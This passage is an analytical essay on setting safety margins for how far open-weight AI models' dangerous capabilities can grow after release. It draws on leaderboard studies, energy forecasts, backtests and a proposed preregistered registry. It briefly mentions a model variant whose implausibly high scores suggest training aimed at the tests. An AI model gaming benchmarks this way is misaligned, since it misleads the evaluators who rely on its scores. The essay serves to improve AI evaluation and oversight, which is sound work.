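A margin computed from errors on old releases protects a new one only if old and new errors follow roughly the same distribution, as exchangeability assumes, however heavy the tail. This is doubtful because AI methods change quickly. Developers have published far too few forecasts to check it directly by computing a margin from earlier forecasts and counting how often later releases exceed it. The nearest substitute is a large study of open-weight models' scores after post-training. Energy forecasting offers a test with real forecasts.

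### A score boundary tested on later models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how high a model can score after post-training, given the computation spent on pretraining its base, and whether limits estimated from older models hold for newer ones. They combined results for about 5,000 models, mostly from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with their own tests of over 2,000 more. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and the main analysis uses six benchmarks.

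For each test, they estimated a boundary that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining stay at or below. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining computation, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and L is how far it can rise. The slope β cannot be negative, so more pretraining never lowers the boundary.

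The team fitted the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as ordinary curve fitting would, by minimising the "pinball loss". This loss adds 0.98 for every point by which a score lies above the curve and 0.02 for every point by which it lies below. Suppose two models out of 100 lie above the curve. Raising the curve slightly then reduces the loss from those two by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 per point and increases the loss from the other 98 by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 per point, so moving the curve brings no improvement.

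To test prediction, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the three quarters from then to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it. They compared only amounts of pretraining that occurred in both periods, so the results don't show how well the curve predicts a new model with more pretraining than any model in the record.

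| Test | Estimated boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Gain from post-training | Later models against the older boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | smaller | coverage within 2 points of 98% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42% | smaller | coverage within 2 points of 98% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70% | smaller | coverage within 2 points of 98% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | smaller | coverage within 2 points of 98% |
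| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | large | somewhat too many above it |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | large | too many above it |

An error of 2 points is large when only 2% of models should be above the boundary. If coverage is 96% instead of 98%, twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended. This is still a good result for a method that uses only each model's pretraining computation. The average coverage error on later models was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a single fixed score that ignored pretraining. Lee and Scholtes's interval has the same width for every model, and adjusting the width using even a crude characteristic such as pretraining computation may improve it.

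Together, the last two columns of the table show that the older boundary held up on the tests where post-training adds less but did worse on the two where it adds most. A margin has to cover what post-training adds, so the mathematics result is probably more relevant to open-weight releases. The clearest shortfall in mathematics came between the first and second periods, in the summer of 2024. This was months before reasoning training spread, so a boundary can go out of date without a famous breakthrough.

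Each of these tests also covers only one quarter ahead, while a margin may have to last for years. In a separate calculation over the whole span of the data, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. It also rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, even though that benchmark had looked stable from quarter to quarter. Part of this rise probably reflects heavier pretraining of newer small models, because the calculation fixes the number of parameters but not the computation used to train them.

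The older version of the leaderboard, which had six different tests, gives another reason for caution. Between the first and second periods, the boundary rose a lot on several of them, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). By the third period all six had saturated, which the team attributes to tests that were too old or to severe leakage of the questions. A boundary that is stable for these reasons is a poor basis for predicting how the next model will score.

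### From a population of models to a single release

Zhang and colleagues' boundary describes a population of models, and its calculation uses no pre-release forecasts. The study therefore tests whether the upper range of scores remains stable. That stability is necessary for a margin to apply to later releases, but it is far from sufficient to show that past forecast errors predict later ones.

The boundary also covers 98% of variants, but a release's realised capability depends on its best variant. If a base model has 100 independent variants and the boundary is exactly right, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) that at least one variant exceeds it. For a 95% chance that all 100 stay below the boundary, it would have to be at the 99.95th percentile. Variants of one base model resemble each other, so the true figures are less extreme, but a 98% boundary for variants is still much weaker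 than a 98% bound for a release.

The team chose a percentile over the maximum partly because a single odd result can determine the maximum. Their example is Benchmaxx, a variant of Llama-3.2-1B that scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best variants of the same base reached 36% and 8%. The name suggests training aimed at the tests, though the team did not investigate the cause. Someone planning a training budget can reasonably leave out such a result, but a safety analyst has to retest the model on fresh questions before excluding it, because the result might be real.

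The part of the study most relevant to open-weight releases covers models that came out after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The team separated models built on base-model families already on the leaderboard from those built on new families. Only the first group's results resemble gains after release, because they show what people later did with weights that were already public. A new family may exceed the old boundary simply because its pretraining was better.

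The best scores among the newly tested models mostly stayed below the boundary from the leaderboard, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. The mathematics boundary advanced mainly for models with a lot of pretraining, and there was little sign of a general improvement among smaller ones. This is mildly encouraging for small released models. But the team shows the split between old and new families only in plots, without a coverage figure for each group, so it is unclear how much of the advance came from old weights.

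Old families are well represented in the new data, Proteus-2k. The team's breakdown by family covers 1,346 of the roughly 2,400 models and assigns 1,222 of them to 17 named bases. Judging by release dates, only three of these bases are new (Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-1B and SmolLM3-3B), and they account for 171 models, or 14% of the 1,222. The data are public, so an analyst could find each old base's best score up to successive dates and calculate the gains directly. The developers' estimates would still be missing, but the analyst could use a default score instead.

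### Three decades of energy forecasts

Energy has a longer record of errors in actual forecasts. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) studied 18 quantities, such as the price of natural gas and total electricity sales, from the Annual Energy Outlook, in which the US Energy Information Administration projects prices, production and consumption years ahead. They took past errors from the years 1985 to 2002 and used the outlooks of 2003 to 2014 as new cases. They left out the 2009 outlook because its scenarios didn't match its revised main forecast. The remaining eleven outlooks gave only five outcomes per quantity for forecasts nine years ahead.

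The team compared four ways of putting a probability distribution around the official forecast. To rank them, they used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most x, y is the actual outcome, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A distribution scores badly if it is narrow and in the wrong place, or if it is needlessly wide. For a forecast that is a single number, the score is the absolute error.

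| Method | Quantities for which it did best |
|---|---|
| Normal curve centred on the forecast, with the spread of past forecast errors | 9 |
| Quantiles of past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal curve centred on the forecast, with the spread of past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |
| Quantiles of past errors, unchanged | 2 |

Past errors were useful even though the energy markets, the laws and the agency's own model had all changed. Only 14% of outcomes fell between the outlooks' high and low scenarios. The agency doesn't assign this range a probability, but readers may take it as a guide to uncertainty. For each of the 18 quantities, the best of the four methods beat the scenarios by a statistically significant amount.

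However, the rule that would seem most natural for AI, adding a quantile of the unadjusted past errors, performed worst. It did significantly better than the scenarios for only six quantities. This rule carries over any past tendency to forecast too high or too low, and in energy that tendency did not last. Correcting the official forecast by the median past error made it less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. For example, the agency overestimated coal prices for a long period and then underestimated them for another. In Lee and Scholtes's simulation, the quantile rule corrected a bias automatically, but the simulation was designed to keep that bias constant.

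Bias is more likely to persist in AI forecasts than in energy forecasts. If the estimate is the default score at release, the error equals the gain, which can't be negative apart from measurement noise. Centring the errors on zero would therefore remove a real bias. For the invented record of twelve errors, a normal curve centred on zero gives a 95% margin of 1.645 × 0.44 = 0.72, a factor of about 5 in training computation, while including the average error gives a factor of 12. Energy forecasters could reasonably drop the bias, but an AI evaluator who did the same would set the margin too low. Past errors are still a much safer guide to the direction of later errors than to their size.

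Kaack and colleagues' ranking also has little bearing on strict bounds. The CRPS scores the whole distribution, so a method can rank first by describing ordinary errors well even if its 95% bound is poor. They warn that a normal curve may underestimate extreme events.

### Cases that fail together

Errors in long-horizon energy forecasts are strongly correlated from one outlook to the next, and results in AI records are also correlated, though in a different way. Variants of one base model share its strengths and weaknesses. Models with different bases improve at the same time when a new training method spreads, as several did in January 2025. A record of many models may therefore contain few independent cases.

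Suppose n cases fall into groups of m, and two errors in the same group have correlation r. If each error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

because each error is correlated with m − 1 others. Independent cases would give an equally precise average with a smaller number of cases, the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Twelve cases in three groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, count as 12/2.5 = 4.8 independent cases. Adding more variants of the same base models hardly helps, because the effective sample size never exceeds 6, however large the groups become.

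The same arithmetic can be applied to Proteus-2k, but its groups differ in size, so m becomes the average group size weighted by size, Σm²/Σm. For the 1,222 models on 17 named bases, m is about 85. The models then count as only 28 independent cases if the correlation is 0.5, or about 130 if it is 0.1. Both correlations are illustrative, because no one seems to have estimated r for capability gains. The calculation also ignores new methods that affect several bases at once.

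An effective sample size describes how precisely a record measures an average, so 4.8 is the wrong n for the formula 1/(n + 1), which gives the chance that the next error exceeds the largest past one. Using it would give 17%. If the errors are normal and the new release starts a fourth group of its own, the chance is about 11%. It would be 7.7% if all the cases were independent and 25% if the members of each group always had identical errors. Dependence weakens a bound based on the largest error less than it weakens an average.

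Dependence also means that bounds with correct coverage can all fail at once. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a new method that lifts every model on the market beyond its bound, and that no model exceeds its bound in the other years. Each bound then has 95% coverage, but a regulator responsible for ten open-weight models would see no failures in most years and then ten in a single year. Krüger and Plett's intervals failed in this way for 2020. If simultaneous failures are much worse than scattered ones, the regulator needs a bound on the number of failures in a bad year, which requires a record covering many years as well as many models.

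### How much a backtest can show

A backtest applies a margin rule to past releases as if they were new and counts the failures. A 95% bound should fail about once in twenty cases, so an analyst might accept any bound that fails at most once in twenty. If the cases are independent, the probability of passing is as follows:

| True coverage of the bound | At most 1 failure in 20 cases | At most 14 failures in 200 cases |
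|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 92% |
| 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 85% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 7% | under 0.1% |

A bound with 90% coverage fails twice as often as a 95% bound should. If it passes as a 95% bound whenever it fails at most once in 20 independent cases, it has a 39% chance of passing (0.9^20 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19). The same test rejects a true 95% bound 26% of the time. It takes around 200 independent cases to tell the two apart with less than a 10% risk of error either way.

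The test is even weaker when cases fail in groups. If the twenty cases form five groups of four whose members all fail or succeed together, the 90% bound passes whenever no group fails, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. The record of AI forecasts doesn't yet contain twenty usable cases, even counting grouped ones, so a clean backtest would be weak evidence for a margin. A bad backtest would be more informative, because a correct 95% bound would produce five or more independent failures in twenty only about 0.3% of the time.

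Analysts can also spoil a backtest by using it to choose the method. Kaack and colleagues report doing this with one of their comparison forecasts, a straight line through recent observations. They tried windows of 5 to 10 years and kept the seven-year window because it did best in the test period. With that window, the line significantly beat the official forecast for eight quantities, but a forecaster in 2002 could not have known which window to choose. An AI analyst who tries several scales, horizons and baselines, then publishes the margin with the best backtest result, overstates its accuracy in the same way.

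Even without such choices, out-of-sample errors can be much larger than the fit suggests. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) describes neural networks fitted to a well-known airline series. The standard deviation of their errors was about twice as large on new observations as on the observations used to fit them, and the ratio was even higher for the more complicated networks. Chatfield lists a changing environment among the reasons intervals are too narrow, along with wrong models, estimated parameters and errors that aren't normal.

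### What to do about drift

If the distribution of errors is drifting, an analyst can give recent cases more weight, widen the margin, or refit it after a failure, though each option has a drawback.

**Weighting recent cases** more heavily reduces the influence of releases from another era, but leaves fewer effective cases in an already short record. Suppose each of the twelve invented releases gets 80% of the weight of the next newer one. The weights then sum to 4.7, and the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², is 7.8 before allowing for groups. If the new release gets the same weight as the newest past one, it holds 1/5.7, or 18%, of the total weight. The largest past error is then an 82% bound by weighted rank, compared with 92% without weights.

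Weighting by recency also reduces the influence of rare events in the older data. If the error of 1.6 belonged to the oldest release, it would get only 1.5% of the total weight. An analyst who believes that ordinary gains have changed but that surprises are as likely as before should not discount both at the same rate.

Kaack and colleagues tried two weighting schemes. One gave more weight to past errors from situations resembling the present, and the other looked for breaks in the series and weighted the intervals between them. Both improved on the plain quantile rule only in some cases, and the team left them out of the main analysis. They think weighting could do better with more data, but forecasters of open-weight AI capabilities have less data than they did.

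**Widening the margin** keeps all the cases and needs no estimate of how fast old ones lose relevance, but it is hard to choose how much to widen it. Chatfield retells an example from the statistician Draper in which ten economic models used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. An audit attributed only about 20% of the total variance to the uncertainty that an analyst normally counts after choosing one model, so an interval based on that share alone is less than half as wide as it should be.

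Correcting for that would more than double the width. For the invented record, doubling the margin from 1.6 to 3.2 turns a factor of 40 in training computation into a factor of about 1,600. Chatfield warns that widened 95% intervals can be of little use except to show how uncertain the future is. A margin that no model could satisfy doesn't help a developer decide which models to release, and a regulator may start to ignore it. Some forecasters prefer 50% intervals, which are narrower and easier to get right, but a margin that fails half the time is too unreliable for safety.

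Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting a new boundary when too many models in the next period exceed the old one, as will happen if a new kind of training raises scores at a given level of computation. They also found that testing only the most informative models recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

Refitting after a failure works well for a leaderboard with new results every quarter, because an outdated boundary does little harm in that time. With open weights, people have already downloaded the model involved by the time a failure triggers the refit. Other developers may also have released models under the same margin while the analyst waited for twelve-month outcomes. A single failure is also weak evidence of drift, since even a correct 95% bound has a 64% chance of at least one failure in twenty independent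 cases.

A more gradual rule adjusts the margin after every outcome. With an intended failure rate α and a step size γ, it raises the margin by γ(1 − α) after a failure and lowers it by γα after a success. After T releases with F failures, the margin has changed by γ(F − αT). Rearranging gives

F/T = α + (change in margin)/(γT)

As long as the margin stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the failure rate approaches α however the errors drift. But this guarantee applies only in the long run. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, six failures and fourteen successes over twenty releases satisfy the formula exactly. They raise the margin by 0.5 and give a failure rate of 30%, and the developers would have underestimated six irreversible releases.

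For open-weight models, refitting the error distribution on a fixed schedule seems the best starting point, because it uses new evidence without reacting to every failure. The refitted distribution still needs some widening, especially when a promising method has appeared but no release in the record has been out long enough to show its effect.

### When better testing shrinks the errors

Developers can also cause drift. If they respond to large past errors by testing harder before release, with better scaffolds and fine-tuning, their estimates will rise towards what outsiders would eventually achieve, and later errors will shrink. A margin based on the old errors will then be too large.

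A regulator who applies a fixed historical margin would not only get overly cautious bounds but also reward developers for testing less thoroughly. In the invented example, an estimate of 1.0 and a margin of 1.6 gave a bound of 2.6, or a factor of 400. With more thorough testing, the same developer might find that enhancements already reach 1.5. Adding the old margin now gives 3.1, a factor of about 1,260. The model is no more dangerous than before, since outsiders would have found those improvements anyway, but the developer's bound has tripled because of the better testing.

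The remedy is to recompute the old errors under the new testing procedure. If the procedure would have raised each of the twelve old estimates by 0.5, every past error falls by 0.5 and so does the margin, from 1.6 to 1.1. The bound for the new model returns to 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6. In practice the procedure would raise some estimates more than others, and those with the largest errors might rise the most or the least.

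Hindsight limits this approach, because today's testers know which methods later worked on the old models. Restricting them to tools and papers that were public on each release date would help, though they would still know which of those tools turned out to matter. A simpler alternative is to use the default score, which doesn't change when a developer does extra testing for dangerous capabilities. This removes the penalty for extra testing but gives the developer no credit for it.

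Outsiders also get better at improving released models, which tends to make forecast errors larger. AI agents can now carry out post-training themselves, as in the PostTrainBench experiments, so each released model may be searched more thoroughly for capability gains than its predecessors were. Errors on past releases would then understate errors on later ones. A developer could therefore be wrong to reduce its margin even if its own testing has improved, and the outcomes that would show this arrive only a year or more after the weights are public.

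## How far does the margin move when the choices change?

Developers setting a margin now can't wait years for better data on outcomes, so they have to answer most of the questions raised so far with assumptions. The invented record of twelve errors can show how much each assumption changes the margin.

### One calculation, changed one step at a time

The starting calculation uses the simplest choices:

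1. The developer of a new model estimates that a year of enhancement will be worth a factor of 10 in training computation, or 1.0 in base-10 logarithms.
2. The twelve past errors, all measured at 12 months, have a mean of 0.367 and a standard deviation of 0.456 (dividing by n − 1).
3. If errors are normal, the 95% margin is 0.367 + 1.645 × 0.456 = 1.117, a factor of 13.
4. The bound for the new model is 1.0 + 1.117 = 2.117, a factor of about 130.

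Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Margin (log10 units) | Factor in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 13 |
| Errors of 0.5 or more were three times as likely to be recorded | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| Errors of 0.5 or more were a third as likely to be recorded | 1.49 | 31 |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| Normal, with the mean and standard deviation treated as uncertain | 1.22 | 17 |
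| Normal, fitted to the multipliers instead of the logarithms | 1.37 | 23 |
| Half the past estimates already included a fine-tuning gain of 0.3 | 1.31 | 20 |
| 99% instead of 95% | 1.43 | 27 |
| 24 months, errors grow with the square root of time | 1.58 | 38 |
| 24 months, errors grow in proportion to time | 2.23 | 170 |

The second and third rows reweight the three large errors to allow for selection. The second row gives each a weight of 1/3, which produces a weighted mean of 0.247 and a standard deviation of 0.315. With unequal weights, the sample is equivalent to having 10.7 equally weighted cases, and correcting for that raises the standard deviation to 0.331 and the margin from 5.8 to 6.2. The third row gives each a weight of 3, which would be appropriate if secrecy had kept most large errors out of the record.

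**Shape.** The t fit fixes the degrees of freedom at 3 and estimates the centre (0.245) and scale (0.230) by maximum likelihood. The 95th percentile of a standard t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is 2.353, so the margin is 0.245 + 2.353 × 0.230 = 0.79.

**Baseline.** Suppose six of the twelve developers had fine-tuned their models before release and included the resulting gain of 0.3 in their estimates, while the new developer has only a default score. Those six errors are 0.3 smaller than they would be with default scores, so the analyst adds 0.3 to each. The mean rises to 0.517. The new standard deviation, and therefore the margin, depends on which six errors are adjusted. The margin is 20 if their average recorded error matches that of the other six, 14 if they are the six smallest errors, and 28 if they are the six largest.

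**Time.** The last two rows multiply every error by √2 or by 2. In an intermediate case, the second year adds errors that are as large on average as the first year's but unrelated to them. The mean then doubles, the standard deviation grows only by √2, and the margin is 62. With the saturating curve from the earlier example, the margin would be only 19. The developer's estimate would also have to be for 24 months.

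In this table, the margin depends most on the horizon and second most on the assumption about selection, which moves the 12-month margin from 6.2 to 31. The choice between a normal and a t distribution changes the margin less, by about a factor of two.

### Choices that compound

Changing one choice at a time can understate its effect if that effect depends on the other choices. The next table therefore gives the 24-month margin for every combination of three choices.

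| Selection and growth | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, square root of time | 38 | 13 |
| No selection, proportional to time | 170 | 37 |
| Large errors over-recorded, square root of time | 13 | 6.2 |
| Large errors over-recorded, proportional to time | 38 | 13 |

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, describe a way to measure how much each choice matters in such a table. They group results that differ only in that choice, measure the spread within each group, and take the average or maximum of those spreads. By this method, all three choices matter about equally here, each moving the margin by a factor of about 3 on average and about 4.5 at most.

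Selection and the shape of the distribution each changed the 12-month margin by a factor of only 2.1. If errors grow in proportion to time, the logarithm of every margin doubles by 24 months, so the ratio between any two margins is squared. Each factor of 2.1 then becomes about 4.4, which makes the shape important at 24 months even if its effect seemed minor at 12.

### A range of margins is not an interval

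The eight margins range from 6.2 to 170. Each is a 95% bound if its own assumptions hold, but the range is not a 95% interval for the right margin, because it depends on which assumptions the analyst tried. Adding the case in which secrecy hides large errors would raise the top of the range to about 950.

Social scientists call this kind of exercise a multiverse analysis, which means running one analysis under every defensible combination of choices. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn against reading the results as a probability distribution, a mistake known as the "illusion of probability". A result is no more likely to be correct because many combinations produce it. In the table above, 13 appears three times only because over-recording and a t distribution happen to lower the margin by similar amounts.

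Averaging has the same problem and also hides the disagreement. Averaging the logarithms of the eight margins gives 25 and averaging the factors themselves gives 41, but none of the eight analyses supports either number. If errors are normal, unselected and proportional to time, the next error has a 24% chance of exceeding 25. If errors follow a t distribution and grow with the square root of time, and large ones are over-recorded, the chance is 0.8%. A reader who sees only the 25 can't tell that under one defensible analysis it is a very poor 95% bound.

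A more careful method mixes the eight distributions with equal weights and takes the 95th percentile of the mixture, which is about 35. The equal weights are an assumption, though, and nearly half of the probability above that value comes from a single analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a summary discards the structure of the results, such as whether they cluster.

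The opposite mistake is to include unreasonable choices. Linde and colleagues describe an analysis of political science findings that used 3.6 billion combinations of choices. A critic said it overstated uncertainty because many of the combinations were poorly justified, and the results became more stable when most of those were removed. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) also advises leaving out nonsensical and redundant combinations.

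Deleting the error of 1.6 would lower the 12-month margin to 4.6, but this is defensible only if a re-test fails to confirm the result. The symmetrical t fit is also doubtful for an upper bound, since two of the twelve errors exceed its 95% margin. If the margin is for a dangerous capability, secrecy makes it hard to justify giving large errors less weight. Excluding these options leaves only 38 and 170 in the table. An analyst should publish both, each with its assumption about growth. The disagreement doesn't need resolving if the developer would make the same decision at either value.

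### What more data would settle

Waiting is the easiest way to find out how errors grow with time. The twelve models are already public, so testing them again at 24 months would replace the assumption with twelve measured errors. More releases would also make the estimates of the mean and standard deviation more precise, and would provide some evidence about the shape of the distribution, though probably never enough for a 99.9% bound.

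The selection factor can't be settled this way and needs the random sample of releases described earlier. The baseline problem is one of documentation, and developers could remove it by adding one sentence to each model card stating whether the estimate included fine-tuning.

Other choices depend on what the margin is for. A 12-month margin may be enough for a company that will keep a model on its own servers and replace it within a year, but for published weights it covers only the first year of a much longer period of use. The choice between 95% and 99% depends on how much harm an underestimate would do and what would be lost by withholding the model. Another choice is whose efforts the bound must cover. Data on past errors can't be used to make these choices, so the person making the release decision should make them before seeing the margins.

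### A record designed in advance

A record that removed most of the other choices would need four rules.

1. **Every release above a set size counts.** The size could be an amount of pretraining computation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can fix such a rule before the models exist. Its protocol, registered on 25 March 2026, defined which future models would be eligible, and the researchers later tested six of them.
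2. **The developer files numbers before the weights are public.** For each test, it states the best score it expects after 6, 12 and 24 months, and a score that it thinks has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The filing names the test version, the settings and the budget of the people trying to improve the model. If a developer files nothing, the registry enters the default score.
3. **Testers measure every model again on those dates.** They use the same questions and test the original weights and the best public variants. They also spend a fixed budget on improving the model themselves.
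4. **The registry publishes every result, including "no improvement found".** For dangerous capabilities, it could publish the size of the error and withhold the method.

The 5% figures would let analysts check the developers' own bounds directly. They would also show how overconfident developers are, as Shlyakhter's comparisons did for physicists and energy forecasters.

Fixed test dates are important because testing only on triggers, as the usual proposals do, would measure models mainly when somebody already expected an improvement, which would bring back the selection problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends new tests after any material change in areas such as post-training, tool use or the release mode. Goemans and colleagues suggest reassessing deployed models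 when new techniques emerge. Both would help to catch a dangerous gain early, and the extra tests do no harm if the margin uses only the scheduled ones.

The best public variants may be hard to find. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, often across jurisdictions. Because the testers also make their own fixed-budget attempt, each release has at least one comparable measurement.

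### What already exists

The EU Code comes closest to a legal duty of this kind, and it requires a forecast as well as a safety margin. Under Measure 1.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. The forecast covers the company's next models but not later gains on a model already released. Measure 3.4 allows risk estimates as vague as "moderate".

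The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months, which resembles a schedule of re-tests. The duty applies only while a model is among the company's most capable on the market, so it can lapse when a successor appears, even though people are still improving the old weights. The Code also exempts models whose capabilities haven't changed, and a developer might apply this exemption to weights it has not altered itself. The public gets at most summaries of the reports.

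Government evaluators have supplied independent scores on stated scales. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks after the model's release, places the model on the agency's Elo-like scale, with confidence intervals. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and did not test versions with the built-in safeguards removed. The assessment contains no forecast and no date for a second test.

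The timing was better for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. This result would have been a natural baseline for a filed forecast, but the agencies didn't estimate what the same weights might do a year later. The assessment covers only cyber capabilities, and the overall score comes from ExploitBench alone.

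These programmes also show why a registry has to fix the test conditions. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9) on ExploitBench in CAISI's first assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference probably comes from how the evaluators ran the test, but it would look like a gain in a record that left out the test conditions. AISI partly avoids this problem by using a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 narrow cyber tasks for historical comparisons. It chose the open-weight models in its published comparison because they were candidates to lead in cyber capability, so it too lacks a sample of all releases. It also says it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly, because it did not pursue specific ways of drawing out better performance.

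The closest example of forecasts checked against outcomes concerns closed models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new OpenAI model to predict how often it would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Across three releases, predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, when a behaviour predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses occurred 35.2 times.

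The team also reported that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. A record of errors must include unfavourable results like this one. But the forecasts used a method that was changed after GPT-5.4's release, so they were not strictly filed in advance. The check also relied on OpenAI's own traffic, which a developer can't collect from people running downloaded weights, and it measured misbehaviour rather than capability.

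Reporting standards partly cover the filing step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if a developer states whether it registered its interpretation of possible results beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public, timestamped plan existed before a test was built. Neither asks for a prediction of later scores. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that publication venues in AI research did not require preregistration.

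If 20 releases a year qualified, a registry could produce a usable margin two years after it started. All of the first year's filings would have 12-month outcomes by then, just enough for a 95% bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Collecting the 59 cases needed for reasonable confidence in a particular bound would take about four years, and collecting the 99 needed for a 99% bound would take about six. These times assume that the releases are exchangeable. A new training method that improved a whole year's models at once would make the wait longer.
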